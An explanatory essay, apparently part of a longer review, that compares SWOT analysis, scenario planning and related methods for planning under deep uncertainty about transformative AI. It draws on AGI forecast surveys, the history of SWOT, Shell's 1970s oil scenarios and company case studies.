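# Strategic planning methods under deep uncertainty about transformative AI: SWOT, scenario planning, assumption-based planning and robust decision-making

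## Deep uncertainty about AI and the four planning methods

Strategic planning is how organisations such as governments, armies and companies set long-term aims and decide how to spend their money, staff and time on them. Since the 1950s, managers and researchers have devised structured methods for it, including SWOT analysis, scenario planning, assumption-based planning and robust decision-making. These four differ most in how their users deal with a future that nobody can predict.

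That difference matters in planning for artificial intelligence (AI). A ministry that plans schools, or a company that hires office staff, makes commitments that last ten years or more, but AI experts disagree by decades about when the technology will be able to do the work in question.

An insurer does not know whose house will burn next year, but it can use records of past fires to estimate how many will and set its premiums to match. Economists use the word risk for this kind of uncertainty, in which people can list the outcomes and estimate the odds. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, defined a harder condition, deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Any one of these is enough, so two officials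 who accept the same forecast can still face deep uncertainty if one cares mainly about security and the other about growth.

The usual way to choose under risk is to weight each outcome by its probability and pick the action with the best average result. Under deep uncertainty, there are no agreed probabilities. An analyst can supply estimates anyway, but the answer will then depend largely on whose estimates are used.

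### Forecasts of human-level AI

Much of the argument about AI concerns the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whatever its exact abilities.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) is a RAND review of AI forecasts. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it against the original sources. It reports that AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. A similar survey one year earlier had produced a median of 2060. Some leaders of the companies that build the most advanced systems expect human-level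 AI between 2026 and 2029.

Forecasts depend even more on the definition used than on which experts are asked. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2116 for the "full automation of labor", 69 years after their median for machines that can do every task better than people. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, since full automation would require the economy to adopt the machines. The questionnaire does not really support this explanation, because AI Impacts, in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), told the 2,778 researchers in both cases to consider what would be feasible and to ignore adoption. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations, but it is hard to see which occupation would be left once machines could do every task better, so much of the gap seems to come from phrasing.

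Newer figures show the same sensitivity. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its demanding definition required AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on short-range questions, said 2047. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site with an easier definition, the figure in early 2026 was about 2033.

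Clearer definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace this to unsettled questions of cause and effect: whether more computing power will be enough for present methods to reach AGI, how fast businesses would adopt it, and how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a pilot study asked forecasters a version of the last question, how likely it was that six years of progress would fit into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters 8%. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation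 of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about timing and about what governments should do, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies.

AI meets every part of the definition of deep uncertainty. Experts disagree about how the technology will develop, how likely different outcomes are, and how much present benefit to give up for protection against an unlikely disaster.

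### How recent forecasts have fared

AGI has not arrived on any definition that all these groups accept, so nobody has a track record of predicting it, but forecasts of nearer-term developments can be scored. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only group to err towards optimism, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

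| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
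| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were well above most people's, so the typical miss was larger than the table suggests.

There are reasons not to read too much into this. Todd picked the forecasts, and some of them were his own. Most forecasters also expected little effect on output and employment by now, and they were right. The most aggressive public scenario, *AI 2027*, written in April 2025, has turned out too fast overall. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that to about 75% in July. (Even so, the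 scenario was too low on revenue: it gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.)

Forecasting accuracy over one year also doesn't show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. A planner who relied on the middle of expert opinion in early 2025 would have been surprised by the pace of progress in mathematics and programming, but about right on jobs. Nobody could have known in advance which would matter more to a given plan.

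### What people do in each method

Suppose a labour ministry is drafting a ten-year retraining programme, and expects AI to displace office workers gradually.

**SWOT analysis** starts from what managers already know about their organisation and its surroundings. A group, usually in a workshop, fills in a grid of internal strengths and weaknesses and external opportunities and threats, then discusses what to do about them. The finished grid often includes some proposed actions. The ministry's grid might list "experienced trainers" as a strength and "AI replaces clerical work" as a threat. The method does not require the group to say how soon that would happen, how many jobs it would affect or how likely it is.

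**Scenario planning** starts from a decision and a list of the forces that bear on it. Participants look for critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both very important and very uncertain. They often choose two, cross them to get four contrasting futures, and write an account of each. They then check the decision against all four. The ministry might cross the speed of AI progress with the speed at which firms adopt it, and would then have to ask what its programme does if both are fast. The ministry ends up with a small set of stories and some notes on where the plan does poorly.

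**Assumption-based planning** requires a written plan. Planners search it for load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would force a major change, and judge which could fail during the plan's lifetime. For the ministry, "gradually" is clearly one. They then add to the plan actions to keep the assumption true, hedges in case it fails, and signposts, which are observable signs that it is failing, such as a sudden fall in clerical vacancies. A signpost can have a trigger, a value set in advance at which a stated action is due. Sarma and colleagues suggest some triggers for AI.

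**Robust decision-making** is the most demanding of the four methods because it needs candidate strategies, measurable goals and a computer model that connects the two. Analysts run the model many times under different assumptions, look for the conditions in which each strategy misses its goals, and revise the strategies. The results show decision-makers where each strategy fails and which ones do acceptably across most futures. Decision-makers don't have to agree on probabilities beforehand, but they do have to trust that the model covers the possibilities that matter. The ministry would first have to find someone who can model a labour market that includes AI.

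### Three tests

A planning method can be popular and pleasant to use without doing any good. Three tests help to show whether a method does good. They are applied to each case where an organisation used the method or a researcher tried it out.

**Did it help people notice tail risks?** A tail risk is an outcome judged unlikely whose harm would be very large. A method passes if, before the event, its users identified a tail risk they had been ignoring, or took a known one more seriously, in enough detail to act on it. A bare mention is a weak pass at best, because a group that lists fifty disasters will probably include the one that happens, but the list won't help anyone decide what to buy. Defence planning is an example of a full pass, since planners prepare detailed responses to attacks they consider improbable.

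**Did it help people revise their plans?** Passing this test requires a documented change: a budget moved, a project dropped, a hedge funded, or a later change of course when a signpost appeared. It is not enough for participants to say that an exercise broadened their thinking. The change must also follow from what the exercise or the later evidence brought up, because plans change for other reasons, such as a new minister.

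**Did the method help people avoid anchoring?** Anchoring means staying too close to a first number, forecast or expected future when later evidence should change the judgment. A method passes if people revise their estimates when the evidence changes, or if the plan works tolerably in futures other than the one its writers expected. Sarma and colleagues warn in particular against anchoring on futures that are comfortable and seem probable.

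AI forecasting offers a likely example. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate the figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. From 2019 to 2025 METR's main measure, which uses a 50% success rate, had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, 1.5 hours would grow to roughly 3.4 hours by 31 December, though the experts may not have done this calculation. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Following a long trend is usually sensible, but recent data had already suggested faster growth. Todd admits to a similar mistake. His early forecasts often lay halfway between the old trend and the faster one that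 began in 2024, and progress followed the faster one.

### What counts as evidence

Even when an organisation passes all three tests, its planning method may not deserve the credit. The organisation may have been lucky. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who in July 2025 predicted AI's progress in mathematics, but when enough people make forecasts, somebody will be right by chance. Organisations also rarely have a comparison group, and nobody can observe how the same ministry would have done over the same decade with a different planning method. Stronger organisations also plan more. A company with spare cash and capable managers can afford a scenario team, and would probably outperform its rivals without one.

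Forecasts about AI further complicate planning because they affect what they predict. A warning that persuades people to take precautions may later look like a false alarm.

For these reasons, some kinds of evidence deserve more weight than others. Controlled experiments deserve the most, because they randomly assign who uses the method, so the groups should differ in little else. Field studies that measure people or organisations before and after they use a method rank second. They can detect a change, but other events in the same period may have caused some or all of it. A documented case, with dated papers that show what people expected and decided, ranks third. It can show that a plan changed, and sometimes why, but only for one organisation. Testimony from practitioners ranks last, because they remember successes better than failures and some of them sell the method.

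This ranking is based on how well the evidence shows that the method caused the result, and it is a poor guide to how far the result applies elsewhere. Experiments tend to use volunteers who spend an hour or so on an invented problem, with no budget or career at stake. A government can learn more about its own planning from a well-documented failure in a real ministry than from a well-controlled experiment with students, provided the documents were written before the outcome was known.

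## SWOT analysis in British manufacturing companies

SWOT analysis can be done in a morning with few resources, which helps to explain why it is so common. According to *SWOT analysis problems and solutions* (King, Freyn and Morrison, 2023), practitioners use it more often than any other strategic management tool. The most cited study of its use in practice was done in Britain in 1993 and 1994.

*SWOT Analysis* (Hill and Westbrook, 1997) reviewed 50 companies in the Department of Trade and Industry's Manufacturing Planning and Implementation Scheme, a government programme in which consultants worked with manufacturers. More than 20 of the companies had used SWOT, and 14 consulting firms had taken part in those analyses.

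The exercises were very similar. The lists averaged more than 40 factors, and many entries were too general to mean much. Nobody ranked the factors or checked whether they were true. Hill and Westbrook, who called for a "product recall" of SWOT in their subtitle, were most worried that nobody used the lists in the later stages of the strategy process.

A list of 40 unranked factors is not much help in making a decision. A managing director who wants to build a new plant can find five entries in favour, and a finance director who doesn't can find five against. If nobody has checked the entries, neither can show that the other is wrong. An unlikely disaster also looks no different from a minor problem on such a list, so even a company that had written down a tail risk would have had no particular reason to prepare for it. The list clearly cannot help a company revise its plans or budget if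 nobody opens it again.

The study covers only one sector in one country, and Hill and Westbrook describe how people used SWOT, not how the companies fared afterwards. It also can't show whether the same managers would have ignored the output of a better method. The consultants used SWOT partly to get to know the business, and may have had no reason to return to their notes once they had done so. A good discussion can also change a manager's mind without showing up in any later document. But it is hard to blame the pattern on one bad consultant, because it appeared in the work of 14 consulting firms.

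### Surveys of SWOT users

One survey seems to show that SWOT does harm. Menon and colleagues (1999), in the *Journal of Marketing*, asked 212 managers from Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, about marketing strategies their firms had recently carried out. Scott Armstrong, a marketing researcher at the Wharton School, took the results as proof that SWOT "harmed performance", but his note *Don't Do SWOT* (2011) gives no figure for the size of the effect.

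A survey of this kind can show at most that SWOT and poor results went together, so "harmed" is too strong. Companies in trouble may be more likely to do a SWOT analysis, and managers who know that a strategy failed may remember the planning less favorably.

Armstrong thinks SWOT does harm because people who fill in the grid come up with ideas and judge them at the same time, which he expects to narrow the range of strategies they consider. They may also think their planning is done and skip steps such as setting objectives or working out the return on each option, as he had seen business students do with case studies. His worry is plausible, but one survey and one review of 20-odd companies are little evidence for his conclusion that SWOT is "not justified under any circumstances".

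He recommends replacing SWOT with a formal written process: set objectives, generate alternatives, evaluate them, monitor the results, and win the commitment of the people affected at each step. He counted 28 studies of formal planning, of which 20 found better performance, five found no difference and three found worse performance. The count is weak evidence about SWOT, since companies that plan formally may well use SWOT too. Other reviewers are less confident about planning in general. *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research* describes the results as mixed and inconsistent.

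A controlled experiment would provide stronger evidence. In an earlier paper, Armstrong noted that researchers had published only one field experiment on formal planning. He proposed a laboratory version in which teams would make marketing decisions about real but disguised situations, and only some of the teams would first be taught planning. The same design could test SWOT. Meissner and Wulf's comparison of scenario planning with traditional planning tools comes close, although they were mainly interested in scenarios.

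The most direct follow-up to the British study is a survey, again by King and colleagues. They asked 41 people who had carried out SWOT analyses at work about Hill and Westbrook's complaints, mostly using a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

| Hill and Westbrook's complaint | What the 41 practitioners reported |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the factors | They often consulted outside data (average 3.73) and ran analyses (3.61) |
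| Nobody ranked the factors | They usually knew which factors mattered most (3.49, on a scale of agreement) |
| Nobody used the results later | Results often went directly into strategy (3.78) |
| The lists were too long | They sometimes had too many factors, though 83% listed three to six per box |
| The wording was vague | Unclear and ambiguous wording came up about half the time |

Three to six factors per box makes 12 to 24 per grid, well below the British average. Perhaps practice has improved since the 1990s. But the respondents were describing their own work, and King and colleagues found them through LinkedIn groups for strategy and intelligence professionals, who would like to think their analyses get used. Some answers are also odd, since every company in the sample supposedly had revenue of at least $1 billion a year, yet 29% had fewer than 200 employees. Hill and Westbrook reviewed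 actual exercises, so their account deserves more weight.

King and colleagues also considered a proposal from an earlier review of the SWOT literature, that the method works best in a stable market. They concluded that practitioners had been working in one, because median American unemployment and inflation between 2011 and 2021 were slightly below the averages for the same decade, and consumer spending and investment were high. These figures don't describe any particular company's market or show whether SWOT worked better when markets were calm, so the proposal remains untested. If it is right, SWOT may be poorly suited to planning for transformative AI, which could make markets less stable.

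### The original procedure

Years before the British study, Piercy and Giles blamed SWOT's users in *Making SWOT Analysis Work* (1989), writing that people normally did the analysis very badly and to little effect. They proposed a five-point remedy. Historians of the method have since made the stronger defence that today's grid leaves out most of the original procedure.

In *The origins of SWOT analysis*, Puyt, Lie and Wilderom (2023) reconstructed that procedure from archives and interviews. They credit it to Robert Stewart, who led a planning research group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a Californian organisation that sold planning research to large companies. Stewart's group published it in 1965 as SOFT, for satisfactory, opportunities, faults and threats.

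1. All managers wrote down eight to ten key planning issues for their own units.
2. They graded each issue, with evidence, as something satisfactory to safeguard, an opportunity to open, a fault to fix or a threat to avert.
3. Small groups of managers discussed the issues several times, with instructions to consider the needs of everyone with a stake in the firm.
4. The groups' proposals went to an executive planning committee, which used them to set the company's purposes and strategies.

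Every entry therefore gave somebody a task. *Origins of SWOT Analysis* (Puyt, Lie and colleagues, 2020) quotes Stewart's wording, which required managers to say how to "safeguard the satisfactory" and "avert the threats to future operations". The categories were also divided by time, with satisfactory things and faults in the present and opportunities and threats in the future. Today's grid mainly separates what is inside the organisation from what is outside it.

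Puyt, Lie and Madsen (2024), in *From SOFT approach to SWOT analysis, a historical reconstruction*, found the words strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats together in a 1967 SRI report. The two-by-two grid first appeared in 1974, in a book by the British consultant John Argenti. SRI restricted its reports to paying subscribers, so the acronym became much better known than the instructions for using it. Another account places the origin of SWOT at Harvard Business School. Martin (2021), in *SWOT is a Dreadful Way to Start a Strategy Process*, suspects that Albert Humphrey, the SRI consultant who usually gets the credit, learned the idea there as a student in the 1950s. But if Stewart was the originator, where Humphrey studied matters less. Puyt, Lie and Madsen also found no support for the Harvard claim in the papers of the 1963 conference that supposedly spread the idea.

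On paper, Stewart's procedure addresses most of Hill and Westbrook's complaints, because managers had to bring evidence and the committee was waiting for the results. It does less to shorten the lists or rank the issues. The limit of eight to ten issues applied to each manager, so a company with six unit heads would have started with 48 to 60, more than the British average. "Grading" an issue meant choosing its category, so managers would have had to identify the important ones in discussion.

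Nobody has shown, however, that SRI's planning framework improved companies' decisions. Puyt, Lie and Madsen traced the framework to four clients: Owens Corning Fiberglass in the United States, Henkel in Germany, the bookseller W.H. Smith in Britain, and the Norwegian Productivity Institute, which passed it on to Norwegian companies. SRI's consultants wrote a report for Henkel in 1967 on the strengths and limitations that mattered most for its future, and one of them became the first director of Henkel's planning department and stayed until the early 1980s. This shows that Henkel was satisfied with the work, but not that it made better decisions as a result. Puyt, Lie and Wilderom call for archival research into how companies used the method.

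Puyt, Lie and Madsen's conclusion that Argenti's grid has no theoretical connection with SOFT also weakens the defence. If they are right, the grid is more a separate tool with a similar name than a reduced form of Stewart's procedure, and the merits of the old procedure don't carry over to it. The history is a good reason to try SOFT again, preferably in an experiment, but it gives little support to the grid, which is what a manager is likely to find in a textbook today. *The origins and institutionalization of SWOT analysis*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation, describes the original method as diluted and largely forgotten.

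### A grid for an AI regulator

Suppose the heads of a national AI regulator held a SWOT workshop in April 2026 and sensibly limited each box to two entries.

| | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the regulator | Strengths: legal power to demand safety documents from developers; staff who have tested AI models | Weaknesses: pay far below that of AI companies; little computing power |
| Outside the regulator | Opportunities: developers want one set of rules; foreign regulators will share test results | Threats: AI improves faster than the rules can change; criminals use AI to attack power or water supplies |

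This list is better than most of the British ones because it is short and the staff could check nearly every entry. But they would have trouble using it, for instance to decide what to do about AI improving faster than the rules can change.

That entry covers several different futures. AI might keep improving at the recent pace, so the regulator could cope by revising its rules more often. If AI took over AI research and made six years of progress in two, rules that took two years to write would be six years out of date when they came into force, and the regulator would need emergency powers instead. Progress might also stall, in which case the threat would disappear.

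Some entries would even have to change boxes. The power to demand documents is a strength for a regulator while a few large companies build all the most capable systems. Once thousands of people can run such systems on rented computers, the regulator has nobody obvious to send the demand to, and its reliance on that power becomes a weakness. When King and colleagues found that practitioners sometimes had factors that belonged in more than one box, they treated this as a flaw in the method. Under deep uncertainty, such overlap is to be expected because a factor's box depends on which future occurs.

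The SWOT grid also has no dates, so researchers who expect human-level AI in the 2040s and company leaders who expect it by 2029 could agree on the same grid. In a workshop this can feel like consensus, but they would then disagree about whether to hire 50 people this year.

The grid also has no place for likelihoods. Even the superforecasters' estimate of an 8% chance that six years of AI progress will happen in two is high enough to justify spending money on preparations. On the grid, that possibility takes up part of one line, the same space as low pay.

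Finally, people can fill in the grid without saying what would make them revisit it. The regulator could have decided in April to start drafting emergency rules once METR's 80% figure for software tasks passed three hours. The result of 8 May would have met that condition within weeks. With only the grid, the staff would have had no reason to connect that result with their plan.

A regulator could add columns for dates, likelihoods and triggers to its SWOT grid, or draw a separate grid for each future, and it would plan better if it did. But the improvement would come from these additions, most of which are standard parts of scenario planning and assumption-based planning.

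According to Puyt, Lie and Madsen, SRI's planners were building scenario planning on Stewart's framework by 1976, and in 1979 two of them published a "vulnerability analysis" to extend the framework's treatment of opportunities and threats.

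## Scenario planning at Shell and in other organisations

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell had been writing scenarios for about five years by 1976, when SRI's planners were building theirs. Most organisations that use scenarios now follow some version of Shell's method. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, trace 85% of the scenario studies in one survey to Shell's process, though both used to work for the company.

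### The workshop method

A full exercise takes about ten weeks, with four or five days of meetings. O'Keefe and Wright's *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions* describes the early steps in detail. Schoemaker and Phadnis's *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2025) focuses more on the last two steps, which organisations tend to neglect.

1. The organisers choose a decision, such as how large a factory to build. They interview the managers one by one, because people will admit doubts in private that they wouldn't raise in front of the chief executive.
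2. The group lists driving forces, such as economic growth or new laws, and puts related ones together.
3. From these it picks two critical uncertainties.
4. Crossing the two gives four worlds. The group writes a story about each, explaining how the present could lead to it.
5. The group checks how the decision would turn out in each world, and changes it if necessary.
6. It names early signs that each world is arriving, and somebody keeps watch for them.

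Suppose the labour ministry uses the same two uncertainties, AI progress and adoption, to test a ten-year contract to retrain clerical workers for other office jobs.

| World | What happens to the contract | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves fast, firms adopt it fast | Trainees qualify for office jobs that are disappearing too | Vacancies fall in most office occupations at once |
| AI improves fast, firms adopt it slowly | Few people need places at first, then a great many do | AI does well on tests of office work, but vacancies hold up |
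| AI improves slowly, firms adopt it fast | The contract works about as planned | Vacancies fall in clerical work only |
| AI improves slowly, firms adopt it slowly | The ministry pays for empty places | Few firms buy AI tools for office work |

The contract does well in only one of the four worlds, so the ministry might sign for three years with an option to extend. Schoemaker and Phadnis similarly advise a company that doesn't know whether demand will boom to build its factory in stages.

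The method makes it hard to plan for only one future, but it is less reliable for covering tail risks. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid is on neither of the ministry's axes, so it will appear in the stories only if a participant thinks to add it. Some planners combine many more uncertainties, as the British government has done for AI.

### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Pierre Wack, the planner most closely associated with Shell's scenarios, tried the two-by-two design early on and found it disappointing (*Scenarios*, Wack, 1985). In 1970 he was working for Shell's French company, which did not know how much natural gas would be available or whether France would open up its oil market. Combining these two uncertainties gave four scenarios, but the strategies they suggested were obvious, simplistic and in conflict with one another.

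In 1971 Shell's central planners wrote four scenarios for the whole group. One was free of surprises, and the other three had, respectively, higher taxes in the oil-producing countries, low economic growth, and more use of coal and nuclear power. Top managers did not know how to use them.

Wack concluded that planners should first work out what was already bound to happen. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, towns downstream will have high water within days. His team looked for similar certainties in the oil market by studying each producing country's interests. In Iran, they expected companies to find more oil than they pumped for about five years, and less after that. The country's reserves would then shrink relative to its output in all four scenarios, giving Iran good reason to stop expanding production and push up the price instead. Planners could therefore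 treat a change in Iranian policy as likely whichever scenario occurred.

The standard workshop is closer to Wack's French trial than to this later work. Shell itself also moved away from writing four scenarios, and Millett (2011) notes in *Thinking long-term* that the company's habit of writing two main ones is unusual.

In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab producers cut off oil supplies to some countries, and the price of oil roughly tripled. According to Wack, Shell's management was prepared for such a crisis, though not for its timing. Shell's own history of its scenarios (Shell, 2013) also describes the company's decision-makers as mentally prepared. Wack adds that in 1981, when other companies stockpiled oil after the outbreak of the Iran-Iraq war, Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed.

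Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, gives a less flattering account in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022), which quotes from the scenario books. A Shell paper of January 1971 put oil at no more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later, the highest price in any scenario was $6.15. The planners had raised their estimates considerably, but Jefferson remembers giving Shell's chairman a guess of $10 to $12, and says the actual rise was in line with it.

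Another paper, from May 1973, comes closest to a warning. It set out a single scenario in which developments in the oil market threatened the prosperity of the industrialised world, and urged governments to attend to their energy policies. It described this scenario as "an extreme assumption". Shell's planners therefore deserve credit for taking a tail risk seriously five months before it happened, though Shell's rival BP had already foreseen limits on supply in a 1967 study. Shell's operating companies, which ran the business in each country, still underestimated how badly the shock would hit growth and inflation.

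It is harder to find out what managers did with the warnings. Schoemaker and Phadnis say managers ignored the first scenarios because a small group in London had written them without involving enough senior people. But Jefferson describes one large decision that followed from the scenario work. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, an American company developing a new type of nuclear reactor. The head of planning at the time later recalled that his team's work had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. The Gulf General Atomic investment was costly, and Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that it could not build the reactor profitably. The journalist Art Kleiner writes in strategy+business that Shell often seemed to ignore its scenarios' warnings, and made expensive failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s.

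Jefferson also says that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland were "incorrigible optimists" who missed the next oil shock, after the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979, and prepared too late for the price collapse that followed. Jefferson had a hunch in 1976 that the Shah would fall, and only one member of the team agreed with him. His account is partly about how right he was, and he wasn't at Shell before the 1973 crisis. But he isn't against scenarios, and in 1981 he used one called "Hard Times" to talk Shell's refining planners out of an expansion in Europe. He thinks the team's influence was mostly to reduce enthusiasm for heavy investment.

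The historian Jenny Andersson, who worked in Shell's scenario archives at Oxford, doubts that better planning was the scenarios' main purpose. In *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), she argues that Shell used them to influence other people. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, was presenting oil as a limited resource that should cost more, and Shell wanted governments, the public and its own managers to imagine a different future. It passed the first scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC. Andersson calls the later success story a "mythologization", which Wack's articles began and his follower Peter Schwartz continued at a consultancy that trained the leaders of large companies in the method.

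Her evidence is more about why the planners wrote scenarios than about what managers would have done without them. Still, she found almost no mention in the archives before the late 1980s of the climate effects of burning oil. Those effects were severe and bore directly on Shell's business, although Shell now says its scenarios encourage leaders to consider events that "may only be remote possibilities".

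Dated documents support the claim that Shell's planners thought a price shock was possible. The claim that Shell did better as a result relies mostly on what Wack and the company said.

### Three companies that researchers observed

George Wright of Durham Business School and his colleagues ran scenario exercises in companies and wrote up failures as well as successes, which consultants seldom do.

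*Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team* (Hodgkinson and Wright, 2002) describes the first failure. The nine senior managers of Beta Co. (a pseudonym) already knew that new technology could kill the firm's main product. One thought the firm would be gone in ten years if it didn't change, while others saw no great hurry. The scenarios confirmed the threat, but none of the alternative strategies the managers devised worked in every scenario, and the company carried on as before.

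Hodgkinson and Wright explain this with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. People who see serious risks both in changing course and in not changing, and who don't expect to find a better option, feel acute stress. They relieve it by putting off the decision, passing it to someone else, or exaggerating the merits of what they are already doing. Beta Co.'s managers did all three, and the chief executive's reactions made matters worse.

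The success involved a whisky bottler called CBC Co. that hoped to increase its volume by 25%. In the workshops, an outsider questioned the managers' assumptions, and they began to imagine a future in which distributors controlled the industry. They saw that their flexibility, which they had considered a strength, let customers change orders at short notice and leave CBC with the cost. They proposed to the parent company that CBC should manage supply for the whole group, and a director confirmed 18 months later that it had taken on this role.

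In *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008) compared interviews held before the two exercises. Of the quotations relevant to Janis and Mann's theory, 33% at Beta Co. showed delay, buck-passing or exaggeration, compared with 13% at CBC. Wright and colleagues suggest that organisers could use such interviews to find out whether a team is ready for scenarios.

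That may be right, but two companies are not enough to show it, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the firms probably differed in leadership and much else. The researchers also sorted the quotations by their own judgment after the exercises. A simpler explanation is that only CBC had a workable alternative to its existing plan. Either explanation is discouraging for planners who already fear AI and see no good response to it, because they resemble Beta Co.'s managers more than CBC's. CBC clearly revised its plan, but Wright and colleagues give no figures on whether it prospered afterwards.

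The third company did have alternatives. O'Keefe and Wright worked with Alpha-a, which made electronic control units for specialised engines. In January 2005 it planned to raise its capacity from about 20,000 units a year to 100,000, and its parent company set out to raise more than $34 million for this, its largest investment ever. The prospectus assumed that Alpha-a would end up with 87% of the world market. Most of the data came from Alpha-a's biggest customer.

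That customer had predicted that it would need 5,000 units a month in 2006. It then cut the figure to 4,200 and 3,000, raised it to 3,675, and cut it again. Alpha-a changed the planned size of the expansion as the forecasts changed, so it was not stuck on a first number. It was anchored to a single source, and seems not to have asked what would happen if the customer simply went elsewhere. (The company was also doing a SWOT analysis at the time.)

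In August 2005 the researchers interviewed six directors. All except the chief executive thought the expansion was risky. When the researchers circulated a report of the directors' anonymised comments, four of the six dropped out, including the chief executive. The two who remained helped to write four scenarios based on combinations of economic growth and European legislation on high-technology manufacturing. The expansion looked fragile in these scenarios, and other options did better. Alpha-a went ahead with the expansion anyway. The customer then refused to sign a contract and later said it wanted no more units, and the company lost about $7 million in deposits on equipment.

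O'Keefe and Wright think the directors withdrew because continuing would have called the whole strategy into question, and because some feared for their jobs. Within months, two directors had left and two had been demoted. The researchers wonder whether they should have kept the interview comments to themselves and started on the scenarios immediately.

The outcomes seem to have depended on whether there was a workable alternative and whether the people with the power to adopt it took part to the end. Beta Co.'s managers stayed but found no alternative. At Alpha-a, two directors found better options but could not get the company to adopt them. CBC had managers who stayed, a new role to propose, and a parent company willing to agree.

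Schoemaker and Phadnis, who advocate scenario planning, briefly recall similar problems at other organisations, but they don't present formal studies. Managers at an American transport company developed scenarios for electric trucks, then hesitated to show them to their top executives because they might look like fiction. At a city water utility, most operational managers did not know what to do with the scenarios planners gave them. In their success story, a chemical producer called Alchemy tested its Asian supply-chain strategy in four scenarios around 2011. By mid-2014 the projects that suited most of the scenarios were going smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. This is a good sign, but Alchemy had prioritised the first group from the start, which would have helped those projects anyway.

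### Looking too far ahead

MacKay and colleagues warn in *Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia* (2012) that leaders can suffer from hyperopia, or long-sightedness, meaning that they see the distant future clearly but can't deal with what is in front of them. Organisers of scenario exercises usually worry about the opposite problem, that managers are short-sighted.

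They spent 18 months at a site with about 1,200 employees belonging to "Defenserve", a British company that provides engineering services to the armed forces. Its leaders used scenario planning extensively and had confident views of the next five to 50 years, but took little interest in daily operations. More than 80% of the site's strategic initiatives in the previous decade had failed, and staffing costs were about 25% over budget. After the government cut defence spending in 2010, the leaders looked for new long-term business and paid little attention to what the cuts meant for their existing work.

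MacKay and colleagues do not claim that scenario planning caused this. Leaders who already like thinking about the distant future may choose the method. Many of Defenserve's leaders were also former officers used to giving orders, and for 30 years the company had relied on long government contracts that hid its mistakes.

Their second case is even weaker evidence against scenarios. British Aluminium built a smelter in Scotland and relied on an informal agreement for cheap electricity from a new nuclear power station. The station was badly delayed, power costs rose sharply, and the smelter closed after ten years. The directors had trusted a single optimistic forecast, which scenario planning is meant to prevent.

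MacKay and colleagues recommend guarding against long-sightedness by bringing in a devil's advocate from outside and by combining scenarios with tools that cover shorter periods. The second suggestion seems more useful for a company like Defenserve, whose leaders had plenty of ideas about 2060 but could not agree on their goals for the next two years.

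## Experiments on how scenarios change judgment

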